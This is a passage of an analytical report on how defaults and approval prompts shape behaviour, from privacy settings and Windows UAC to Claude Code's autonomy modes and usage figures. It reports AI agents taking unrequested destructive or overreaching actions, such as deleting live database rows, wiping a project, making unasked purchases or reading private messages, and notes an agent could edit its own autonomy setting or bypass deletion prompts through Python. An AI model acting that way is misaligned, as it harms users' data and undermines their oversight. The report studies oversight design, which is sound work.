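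Even where users had changed the setting, the new audience matched their wishes for only 39% of the photos. One reason may be that Facebook applied a single setting to each album, even if the owner wanted different audiences for different photos in it. Autonomy settings can be just as coarse. A programmer who wants an agent to edit test files freely but never touch the billing code can't get that just by switching from "ask" to "auto", and needs allow rules as well.

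Twelve years later, users still had a poor idea of their settings. In early 2023, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues asked 195 American users what they thought 18 of their Facebook settings were, and compared the answers with the real values collected by a browser extension (*Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, 2025). Every participant got at least one setting wrong or didn't know it, and the average was 5.7 settings. People often thought their settings were stricter than they were. For example, anyone could look up a user by email address by default, but many participants believed that nobody else could find them that way.

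Facebook has changed its defaults repeatedly, so Lowens and colleagues couldn't tell which settings participants had chosen and which they had kept. But someone who wrongly believes a setting is already strict has no reason to look for it. The same could happen with an agent in auto mode if the user missed the one notice and assumes the agent will ask before doing anything serious.

### Years of tightening, then one update

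In 2005, Gross and Acquisti examined more than 4,000 Facebook profiles and found that only 0.06% of users had limited theirs to friends, according to Lowens and colleagues. *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) followed 5,076 profiles from the Carnegie Mellon University network between 2005 and 2011. For years, fewer and fewer of these users let strangers on the network see their personal details.

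Facebook users had been sharing fewer personal details over time, but the trend suddenly reversed between 2009 and 2010. The American Economic Association's *Over time, Facebook users grew more reluctant to share personal details* points out that the reversal coincided with an update to Facebook's privacy settings that many users found confusing, so some of the increased sharing may have been unintentional. Acquisti described the wider problem in a Carnegie Mellon University summary: "While people try to take control of their personal information, the network keeps changing".

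Students tightened their privacy settings slowly, much as American employees joined their pension plans late. Nothing on Facebook prompted them every day to reconsider, so they took years to leave the default, and a single update then reversed part of that change. However, the panel covers only one university and has no comparison group. Facebook also opened to the general public in 2006, which gave students a new reason to hide their details whatever the defaults were.

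Anthropic's August 2026 change of default was gentler in that it left people's settings files unchanged, but that didn't protect programmers who had chosen Manual with a keystroke in each session.

### Cookie banners

European privacy law generally requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing tracking cookies. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested how the design of the consent request affects visitors' choices. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they showed different banners to 82,890 visitors of a German e-commerce site, assigning the versions in rotation.

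Visitors responded to the banner far more often when it was in the bottom left corner, where 37% clicked on it, than when it was a thin bar at the top, where 3% did. The corner banner was more likely to cover the text people had come to read. Of 61 visitors who had clicked and later answered a survey, 44 said that the banner annoyed them and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Very few visitors took the survey, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

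Preselection had an even greater effect. One banner had tick boxes for different purposes, such as analytics and marketing. When the boxes started out ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When they started out empty, fewer than 0.1% did. Utz and colleagues also obtained about 3 million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, the results were:

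| Source of the data | Accepted all, boxes empty | Accepted all, boxes ticked | Default effect |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The German site | 0.2% | 83.6% | 83 points |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.6% | 98.8% | 93 points |

These effects are about three times the average of 27 points in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. But the websites in Cookiebot's data chose their own banners, so the two groups of visitors may differ. The table also leaves out everyone who ignored the banner, including most visitors to the German site. Counting them lowers the default effect there to between 25 and 30 points.

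A banner with equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons is close to an active choice. It got more acceptances than a banner whose only button was an inconspicuous "Accept", which 39% of mobile visitors and 21% of desktop visitors clicked. So at least a third of visitors accepted cookies when that took one click, but almost nobody did when they had to tick boxes. Neither result is a good guide to what people think about cookies, because many visitors apparently just wanted to dismiss the banner as quickly as possible, typically within 4 to 8 seconds.

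Slightly more visitors made a choice if the text mentioned "cookies" instead of "your data". A link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

An approval prompt therefore has its own default, separate from the autonomy setting. People in a hurry are likely to choose whichever answer takes the least effort, such as the one the Enter key selects. If that answer is "yes", a user can stay on "ask" for months and still allow nearly everything. If it is "yes, and don't ask again", the user will soon be asked about almost nothing, even though the setting is still "ask".

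### Windows Vista asks for permission

The closest precedent for an agent's approval prompts is User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007. Until then, most programs on a home computer could make system-wide changes without the user's approval, because most people used an account with full administrator rights. With UAC, which was on by default, Windows dimmed the screen and asked for approval whenever a program tried to make such a change.

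Microsoft designed User Account Control (UAC) partly to irritate customers, hoping that they would stop using administrator accounts and that software companies would stop writing programs that needed one. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) quotes David Cross, a manager who had worked on UAC, telling a security conference in April 2008, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users."

Despite the annoyance, 88% of Vista users had UAC switched on, according to internal Microsoft research that Cross cited. This high rate is weaker evidence than it first appears against the prediction that people tend not to keep defaults that interrupt them, because most users saw few prompts. Cross reported that 66% of sessions had none, counting a session as the time from logging on to logging off, up to a day. Microsoft vice-president Ben Fathi also admitted in *User Account Control* in October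 2008 that Vista's switch for turning UAC off was hard to find.

The switching rule from the theory of defaults would have predicted a similar result. With the invented numbers used there, a user switches away from "ask" only if it raises at least 36 prompts a day. Vista users saw far fewer, and they had to search for the setting that turned UAC off. Fathi mentions that the 12% who had turned it off included some expert users. The 88% who kept UAC on would be a poor forecast for Claude Code's Manual mode, because a programmer who gets 60 prompts a day, most of them with an offer to switch modes, has more reason to switch and an easier way to do it.

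### Nine approvals out of ten

Home users of Vista with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original version and 91% after Service Pack 1, the first major update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit because there were so many prompts.

People see a UAC prompt mostly when they have just started an installation or opened a system tool themselves, so approving it is usually right. If one prompt in a hundred came from a harmful program, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove inattention. To measure that, Microsoft would have had to know how often people approved the harmful prompts. Approval rates for AI agents have the same limitation.

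Stronger evidence comes from a laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Microsoft then tested new designs that showed where a file came from and whether Windows could verify its publisher. With these, 83% could explain the prompt. Much of the problem was apparently that the original prompts were hard to understand, which better wording and layout can fix without reducing the number of prompts.

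The nuisance had the intended effect on software companies. Soon after Vista's release, 775,312 different programs and tasks were triggering prompts. By August 2008, the number had fallen to 168,149, and the share of sessions with at least one prompt had dropped from 50% to 33%. That share probably fell partly because users had finished setting up new computers, but Fathi also credits software companies with rewriting programs that had never needed administrator rights.

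AI vendors can also reduce prompts without asking users to be less careful, as OpenAI does with the sandbox in Codex.

### Why Windows 7 asked less

Windows itself caused about 40% of Vista's prompts, so Microsoft could remove many of them on its own. In Windows 7, which came out in 2009, it kept UAC on by default but made the default less demanding. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* sets out the four levels that users could choose from:

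1. a prompt for every change to the system, as in Vista;
2. a prompt only when a program tries to make changes, and none when users change Windows settings themselves (the new default);
3. the same as the second level, but without dimming the screen;
4. no prompts.

Vista had in effect offered only the first and last of these settings. Windows 7 users could also open the settings directly from a prompt, much as Claude Code users can switch to auto mode from one. A Microsoft manager promised that people would see 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

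Before settling on the new default, Microsoft tried it on people testing an early version, starting half of them on the first level and half on the second. Jon DeVaan wrote in *Update on UAC* in February 2009 that people felt irritated if they saw more than two prompts in a session. About one session in 7 had that many prompts on the first level, compared with one in 24 on the second. The two groups had about the same rate of malware infection.

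If two prompts a day were already the limit of most people's patience, 60 would be far beyond it. But most Vista users complained about the prompts and still kept the default setting. DeVaan reports how the testers felt and what got onto their computers, but not the stay rate, meaning how many kept the level they started on. The post doesn't give the number of testers either, and infections may have been too rare for the test to detect a real difference between the groups.

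DeVaan answered critics of the new default by arguing that malicious software would first need the user's consent to get onto the computer. But the UAC level was itself a Windows setting, so in the test version a malicious program could turn UAC off without triggering a prompt. Readers who commented on the post still wanted a prompt for that change at least. Similarly, if an AI agent can edit the file that contains its own autonomy setting, a strict default protects the user only until the agent changes it.

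Microsoft and Anthropic both concluded that people who see too many prompts stop protecting themselves. Microsoft responded by asking about fewer things. In 2026, Anthropic responded by having an automatic check make most of the decisions, an option Microsoft didn't have in the same form.

### Warnings that people heed

People don't always click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million security warnings that users of the browsers Firefox and Chrome saw in May and June 2013. Some of the warnings were about malicious software or phishing, where a fake site tries to steal passwords. Others, known as SSL warnings, appear when the browser can't confirm that a site is what it claims to be. Users ignored the warnings and carried on to the site at these rates:

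| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

The first two types of warning are almost always right, but SSL warnings are often false alarms caused by a badly configured server. People may have learned this, in which case it would be sensible for them to take SSL warnings less seriously.

Chrome's users ignored SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox's, and false alarms don't explain the difference. Akhawe and Felt considered several other explanations. Getting past the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but they doubt the extra clicks mattered much, because 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Firefox's warning also had stronger language and a picture of a policeman. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, which removed the cases where its users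 would probably have been most careful. This blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Measured approval rates also depend on whether software remembers earlier approvals. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Suppose a user turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The same behavior would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten).

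An allow rule for an AI agent takes routine approvals out of the count, just as Firefox does by storing past decisions, so a product with many allow rules will show a lower approval rate even if its users are no more careful. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, found that eight major browsers had four different policies on how long such a permission lasts.

In Firefox, the permission was permanent by default. The last dialog had a pre-ticked box for remembering the decision, which would stop future warnings for that site. Users unticked it only 21% of the time.

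Chrome's data contain signs of habituation. The most common SSL error made up 56% of its SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired security certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. They also clicked through the common error faster, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. The errors differ in more than frequency, so this is suggestive evidence at best. Google later redesigned the Chrome warning to make the safe option stand out, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, so habituation depends at least partly on a warning's design.

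Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Among Firefox users, 35% of those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 9% of those on Windows. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's warnings about malicious software. All of these users had agreed to share data with the browser makers, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people click through warnings more often than others do.

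A few browser warnings a month are easier to take seriously than 60 prompts a day about ordinary work. The warnings people heeded were rare and nearly always right, and they filled the whole page. A prompt about an agent's request to run a harmless test has none of these advantages. If an agent asked only before deleting data or publishing something, users might heed its prompts as they did Firefox's malware warnings.

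### Asking people once

A company can ask users to choose a setting once, instead of presetting an option or asking about every action. For example, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required iPhones and Android phones since March 2024 to show a screen where users pick a web browser.

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of daily Firefox users in the 27 EU countries with the number in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. It estimated that, from the fifteenth month onwards, choice screens increased Firefox use in the EU by 113% on iPhones and 12% on Android.

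The gap probably has much to do with who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing iPhone users when they opened its Safari browser. Android showed it mainly on new phones, and only if Google's Chrome was the default. Akesson and colleagues estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw it.

Repeating the question may have helped too. The increase on iPhones levelled off at a little under 60% between the fourth and tenth months, then reached 98% by the thirteenth. In the meantime, Apple had removed the "Not Now" button and shown the screen again to people whose default was still Safari.

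The 113% increase may be small in absolute terms. If 1% of iPhone owners would have used Firefox without the screen, 2.1% used it with the screen. Akesson and colleagues had no data on other browsers, so they couldn't calculate how many people left Safari altogether. The result is therefore compatible with the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which an active choice barely changed the market share of Google's search engine. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data for the Firefox study and employs two of the researchers who worked on it.

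The screens show that some people had been using a preset browser only because nobody had asked them to choose. An AI vendor could ask its users in the same way, but the result would depend on whom it asked. Apple showed its second screen to people who were still on the default, whereas Anthropic put its one-time question in August 2026 to people who had set another mode.

### Defaults that the documentation leaves out

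Users can only decide whether to keep a default if they know what it is. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies in October 2026. They searched privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for every setting or action that lets someone limit what the product does or what happens to their data, and found 788. Only 40% came with a statement of the default. The figure was 19% for those that require people to send the company a request to opt out.

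Some of the missing defaults may be visible in the products themselves, where a settings switch is either on or off. Kochar and colleagues also couldn't see all the documentation that requires a login or an enterprise contract. The 788 are mostly about privacy, so the share could be different for autonomy settings alone. Anthropic, for example, documents the starting mode of Claude Code in detail. Kochar and colleagues note that Claude Code now starts in a mode where an automatic check approves actions instead of the user, and they consider this weaker protection than users should get by default.

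Even a documented setting can have a misleading name. Several products offer "temporary" or "incognito" chats, but Claude keeps them for 30 days, Google's Gemini for 72 hours and the search assistant Perplexity for 24 hours. A user who relies on the name may think that nothing is stored, just as a new Codex user may assume that the "Auto" preset means the agent never asks for approval.

A default can also start to allow more after the user has accepted it. Kochar and colleagues built a demonstration in which a user lets an office assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update gives the assistant tools for sending email and tracking the user's behaviour. Without a safeguard, the original consent immediately covers both new tools. In the safer version, the program compares each tool with the categories the user agreed to at the start, and keeps new kinds of tools off until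 the user approves them. Swedish savers had no such safeguard when their default pension fund began to borrow, and very few left.

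## What usage records show about AI autonomy settings

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve nearly every action by default. Anthropic's records from that time are the most direct evidence so far on how people respond to an agent that repeatedly asks for approval. Some users turned the prompts off, while others kept the "ask" setting but used allow rules to avoid many of the prompts. Anthropic collected these figures, chose which to publish, and used several to justify making auto mode the default.

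### Sessions without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 let the agent run without any manual approval, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how many people had switched away from the default. The 20% could mean that one new user in five always skipped approval, or that every new user skipped it in one session out of five.

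Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concluded that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* called the increase slight. It was about four percentage points, though the rate nearly doubled.

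A change in supervision probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose people interrupt auto-approved turns at one constant rate and all other turns at another, and every session has the same number of turns. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40% of all sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others. Such a large gap seems unlikely. Another possible cause, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users attempt harder tasks that need more input from them.

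Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by the reason for interrupting. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that people who turn off the prompts are watching for dangerous commands.

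### Trust, friction or different people

Anthropic thinks the gradual increase in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that the default may explain part of the increase, because everyone started with manual approval and some people may just have taken a while to switch to the setting they preferred. These users would resemble the American employees who joined their pension plans late.

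Some evidence suggests that people have come to trust Claude Code more. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a better agent needs less correction whether or not people trust it more. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, recalled in a conversation on programmer Simon Willison's blog that people still read permission prompts when Claude Opus 4 came out, and said that pressing "yes" was now hard to remember. His comments could reflect trust, but they could equally reflect relief at no longer having to deal with the prompts.

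People may also switch away from the "ask" setting because the prompts annoy them, even if they trust the agent no more than before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts and that many had set up blanket allow rules for convenience. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch. New users also skipped all approvals in a fifth of their sessions, when they had little experience on which to base trust.

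Claude Code's optional sandbox could help show whether people leave "ask" mainly because of trust or friction. Anthropic says the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. With that cut, the invented programmer with 60 prompts a day would get about 10, far below the 36 at which the switching rule predicts they would leave "ask". If friction is the main reason for leaving, people who turn on the sandbox should keep "ask" much more often than similar people who don't. If trust is the main reason, the sandbox should make little difference. Anthropic has the data for this comparison but doesn't make it in either of its two posts.

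It is also possible that no individual user changed. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone in it with 750 sessions had reached that number in at most 152 days, which takes an average of about five sessions a day. The end of the curve therefore includes only very heavy users, while the beginning includes everyone who tried the product.

Suppose that 20% of new users are heavy users who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day, and that the other 80% auto-approve 15% and stop before 750 sessions. The average for new users is then 20%. By 750 sessions, only the heavy users are left, so the average is 40%. This produces the published increase even though no user's auto-approval rate changed.

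There is indirect evidence that people differ in this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. A typical prompt from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared people with similar occupations doing similar work in the same month with the same family of models. But Claude judged each user's expertise from the transcript, and expertise meant knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. The number of actions is also not a direct measure of the autonomy a user allows, because a user can approve each action by hand.

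Human involvement also varies with the complexity of the task. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical when a job has more steps, so heavy users may turn off approval prompts because they do longer jobs.

Anthropic could check whether users changed over time or whether those who stayed were different from the start by looking at the first 50 sessions of people who reached 750. If they auto-approved about 20% of those early sessions, they changed later, but if they were already at 40%, they were different from the start. Without that check, the curve is weak evidence that a typical user drifts away from "ask", and friction explains any drift it does reflect at least as well as trust does.

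### The figures from the summer of 2026

Anthropic published a second set of figures in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. They use different measures from the February study:

| Figure | What it measures | Who or what it covers |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 20%, rising to over 40% | Sessions without any manual approval | People who signed up after 19 September 2025, in late 2025 and early 2026 |
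| 25% | Sessions that start in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |
| 49.5% | People who have written an allow rule for shell commands by hand | Active command-line users in June 2026 |
| 62% | People who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users |
| 97% | Approved prompts | Permission prompts |

The figure of over 40% for auto-approval covers only very heavy users' sessions, while the 25% covers interactive sessions in general, so the two don't show that auto-approval fell. The 25% also excludes a session that starts in Manual and switches to bypass mode a minute later. Some users had also been able to choose auto mode since March, so a session could run with few prompts without using bypass mode.

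The approval rate was 93% in March and 97% in August, but these figures aren't reliable evidence of a trend. People who switched to auto mode between those months mostly stopped answering prompts and so dropped out of the figure. If they had been more careful than the people who remained, the rate would have risen even if nobody's attention had changed. The two figures may also be based on different ways of counting prompts.

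As with Windows Vista's prompts, a high approval rate alone can't show that users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many do. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is a better test of attention because some of the prompts were deliberately dangerous.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan comes up once before a stretch of work, is written in ordinary language, and concerns choices the user cares about. But the menu option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change. Many of the rejections may be requests for a revision, so the figure doesn't show that people would catch dangerous actions in a plan.

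Approving a plan can also switch the user out of the "ask" setting. According to Anthropic, one of the approval options in late November 2026 was "Yes, and use auto mode". A user who has thought hard about the plan might change the autonomy setting with the same keystroke, after giving it much less thought.

### Leaving "ask" and hollowing it out

Some users change a default setting, while others keep it but remove most of its effect, for example by adding broad allow rules or approving every prompt without reading it. Based on the summer figures, the second behavior appears to have been more common.

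About 75% of interactive sessions did not start in bypass mode. Some of these started in accept edits, plan or auto mode, so 75% is an upper limit on the share that started in Manual. Even so, most sessions probably started in a mode where the user had to approve at least some actions.

The share of people who had abandoned the prompts altogether may have been well below 25%, because heavy users account for more sessions. If 10% of users always start in bypass mode, the rest never do, and the 10% run three times as many sessions per person, then 25% of all sessions start in bypass mode.

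Yet most users had loosened the default at some point. If 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, at most 38% had left the shell command prompts unchanged. The share of users who kept the default could therefore be as low as 38% or as high as 90%, depending on whether adding a single allow rule counts as changing it.

The 62% includes people who made only a tiny change. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command counts the same as someone who works in bypass mode every day. The allow rules that people wrote by hand were mostly much broader:

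- 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command.
- Another 43% allowed everything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, a program that executes code the agent has written.

An agent with the second kind of permission might still ask before using the ordinary command for deleting files, but it could delete the same files with a short Python script without asking. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Together, the two groups made up 48% of active command-line users in June, so the "ask" setting gave almost half of these users little protection from shell commands.

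The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The example with a 1% chance of leaving the default at every prompt predicts this kind of gradual change. But new users kept joining, and Anthropic didn't follow a fixed group of people, so this growth doesn't show how fast any one person loosens the setting.

Broad rules also complicate the change of default. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so those commands go through the automatic check. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A cautious user who goes back to Manual after a bad experience with auto mode may therefore end up with fewer checks than it provided, because an old rule they have forgotten lets the agent run Python code.

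If many people left the setting on "ask" but approved actions without checking them, harmful actions should have got through in Manual sessions, and Anthropic reports that they did. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

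Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, though, and it looked only at flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. If its systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in Manual mode, the percentage for auto mode will be lower even if the agent behaves no better. The lack of random assignment also affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code submissions, since productive programmers may have been the first to adopt auto mode.

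### No stay rate for the new default

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the new default took effect on 14 August. By early December, there seemed to be no public figure for how many people had kept it. Anthropic updated its announcement in October without adding one.

The number of sessions in auto mode wouldn't be enough to fill this gap. Anthropic moved people across automatically, so use of the mode was bound to jump in August. A useful set of figures would include:

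- **The stay rate after a week, a month and three months**, among people who had never set a mode and were moved to auto. Anyone who stopped using Claude Code should be left out or counted separately.
- **Where people went when they left.** Someone who switches from auto to Manual wants more control, while someone who switches to bypass mode wants less. A single departure rate would combine the two.
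- **The stay rate for Manual over the same lengths of time**, from people who signed up before the change. Without it, the first figure gives only an upper limit on the default effect.
- **Answers to the one-time question** that Anthropic put to users who had set another mode.
- **Allow rules and the number of prompts a day**, to show how much of "ask" was left for those who kept it.

The figures would also have to count people as well as sessions, and mode changes by keystroke as well as entries in settings files.

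Even then, the comparison would be flawed, because people who signed up in July chose a product that asked by default, and the August price cut would still affect the result. A randomised trial would be far better. Anthropic could run one easily, but it has little commercial reason to publish evidence that customers keep a setting only because it is preset.

Outsiders can measure much less. Anthropic lets organisations export some of their own Claude Code usage data, such as the number of sessions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* linked this kind of data from companies to their code submissions. The median session lasted one minute, and the longest 0.1% lasted more than an hour and a half.

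Jellyfish's data didn't directly record how users launched sessions, and didn't distinguish interruptions from users adding information. Jellyfish measured supervision by the share of a turn in which a human was active. By this measure, 83% of the longest turns had little supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But a turn lasts until the user next types something, so a long turn will nearly always score low, even if the user watches the screen the whole time.

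### Reports of damaged files

Complaints about agents are public, so researchers can study them without a vendor's help. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and concern 13 products. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

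Auto-approval, where users let the agent act without prompts, contributed to 80 of the reports (28%). In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge what they were approving. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run any code in that file. The two categories overlap and together cover 105 reports.

Zhong and colleagues also describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The user had a good reason to do this for that one task, but the protection stayed off afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

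The 28% figure doesn't show how many people auto-approve. People write reports only when they notice a problem, so millions of uneventful sessions leave no public record. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe weaknesses without demonstrated harm, and 49 describe ways to attack an agent. Such reports may come from security researchers who don't resemble ordinary users. Zhong and colleagues also excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

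The 28% doesn't show how dangerous auto-approval is either. Even if every report were a real incident and users reported every incident, calculating the risk would require knowing what share of all sessions were auto-approved, and the vendors hold that data. If the share were 25%, auto-approved sessions would be about 1.2 times as likely as other sessions to end in an incident. If it were 5%, they would be more than seven times as likely.

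Products also start from different defaults. Claude Code, in the version Zhong and colleagues examined, asked before changing a file in the project, whereas Codex and Cursor changed files without asking. An overwritten file could therefore result from a default the user kept in Codex or Cursor, or from one the user loosened in Claude Code.

The reports do show that the harm can be serious. Files were partly or completely unrecoverable in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. Serious losses are probably overrepresented, since few people report a file they quickly restored. Zhong and colleagues built an alternative to approval prompts, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, so they too had an interest in showing that prompts fail.

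### ChatGPT's automatic choice of model

OpenAI has published before-and-after figures for a change to a related setting in ChatGPT. The setting determined how long ChatGPT reasoned before answering, not what it could do without asking permission. Until August 2025, users had to pick from a menu if they wanted a reasoning model, which works through problems step by step. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it added a router, a program that decides whether each question needs a reasoning model.

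That week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Among Plus subscribers, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) inferred from these figures that few people had used the old menu to switch from the default model, GPT-4o.

These increases of at least 6 and of 17 percentage points aren't default effects, because OpenAI changed several other things that week:

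- GPT-5 was a new set of models, and many people would have tried it whatever the default.
- The older models disappeared from users' accounts without notice. OpenAI also reassigned existing chats, so that a conversation with the reasoning model o3 opened in GPT-5's reasoning version, as Willison noted.
- OpenAI fixed faults in the router and raised usage limits after complaints, according to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.
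- GPT-4o returned to the menu for paying users within days.

The figures also count people whom the router sent to a reasoning model without their choosing it. Someone who got a slower answer once and disliked it counts as a user for that day. The figures don't show whether people kept the new default, because OpenAI didn't report how many people overrode the router or how often. Altman published the numbers during a backlash, when good news about the new system was especially welcome to the company.

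OpenAI removed the router for most people on 11 December 2025, when it stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* pointed to most people's unwillingness to wait for reasoning, which can take minutes. OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that let users cut the reasoning short.

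If impatience was the main reason, the router failed as a default partly because it slowed people down. As with approval prompts, the delay was immediate and the benefit, here a better answer, was less obvious. But cost is an equally plausible explanation, and OpenAI made the change for everyone on those plans, including people who were happy to wait.

The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported that by August 2026, free users had to press a "Think" button for more reasoning, while paying users had a slider. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticized free users' loss of all access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that its new default model was better than the previous one. Free users again had to choose reasoning by hand, which fewer than 1% of them had done on a given day before the router was introduced. They hadn't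 left the automatic default themselves, so its removal doesn't show how many would have kept it.

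## What experiments, interviews and surveys with AI users add

Usage records show how often people approve an agent's actions, but rarely whether they should have. In an experiment, researchers can decide beforehand which actions people should refuse and then count how many people refuse them. Interviews and surveys add people's reasons for approving and how much control they say they want.

### Choosing "ask" in advance

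In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of travel planning. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the person's private messages.

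One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another group of 35 first wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never take the action. A third group had an automatic check that settled some actions and left the rest to them.

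The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "go ahead" for 10. The screen preselected nothing, so these were active choices. But people chose before any prompt had interrupted them, and "ask" was between two more extreme options, which may have made it look like a sensible compromise.

Writing rules didn't make people better at stopping the assistant:

| | Approved or refused every action | Wrote their own rules |
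| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 67% |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the group with rules, participants had personally approved 133, and "go ahead" rules let through the other 15.

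Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random but later recruited more people for the rules group only. Among the randomly assigned participants, the difference was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

### Why "ask" did not bring scrutiny

Under an "ask" rule, users decide when the assistant makes a specific and often attractive proposal, rather than in advance as they do under a "never" rule. Someone who dislikes the idea of an assistant spending money may still say yes to $12 of travel insurance the day before a flight.

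Yan had asked participants about similar actions before the simulated day began. Participants in the rules group later got prompts for 56 overreaching actions that matched something they had said the assistant should never do. They approved 24 of them.

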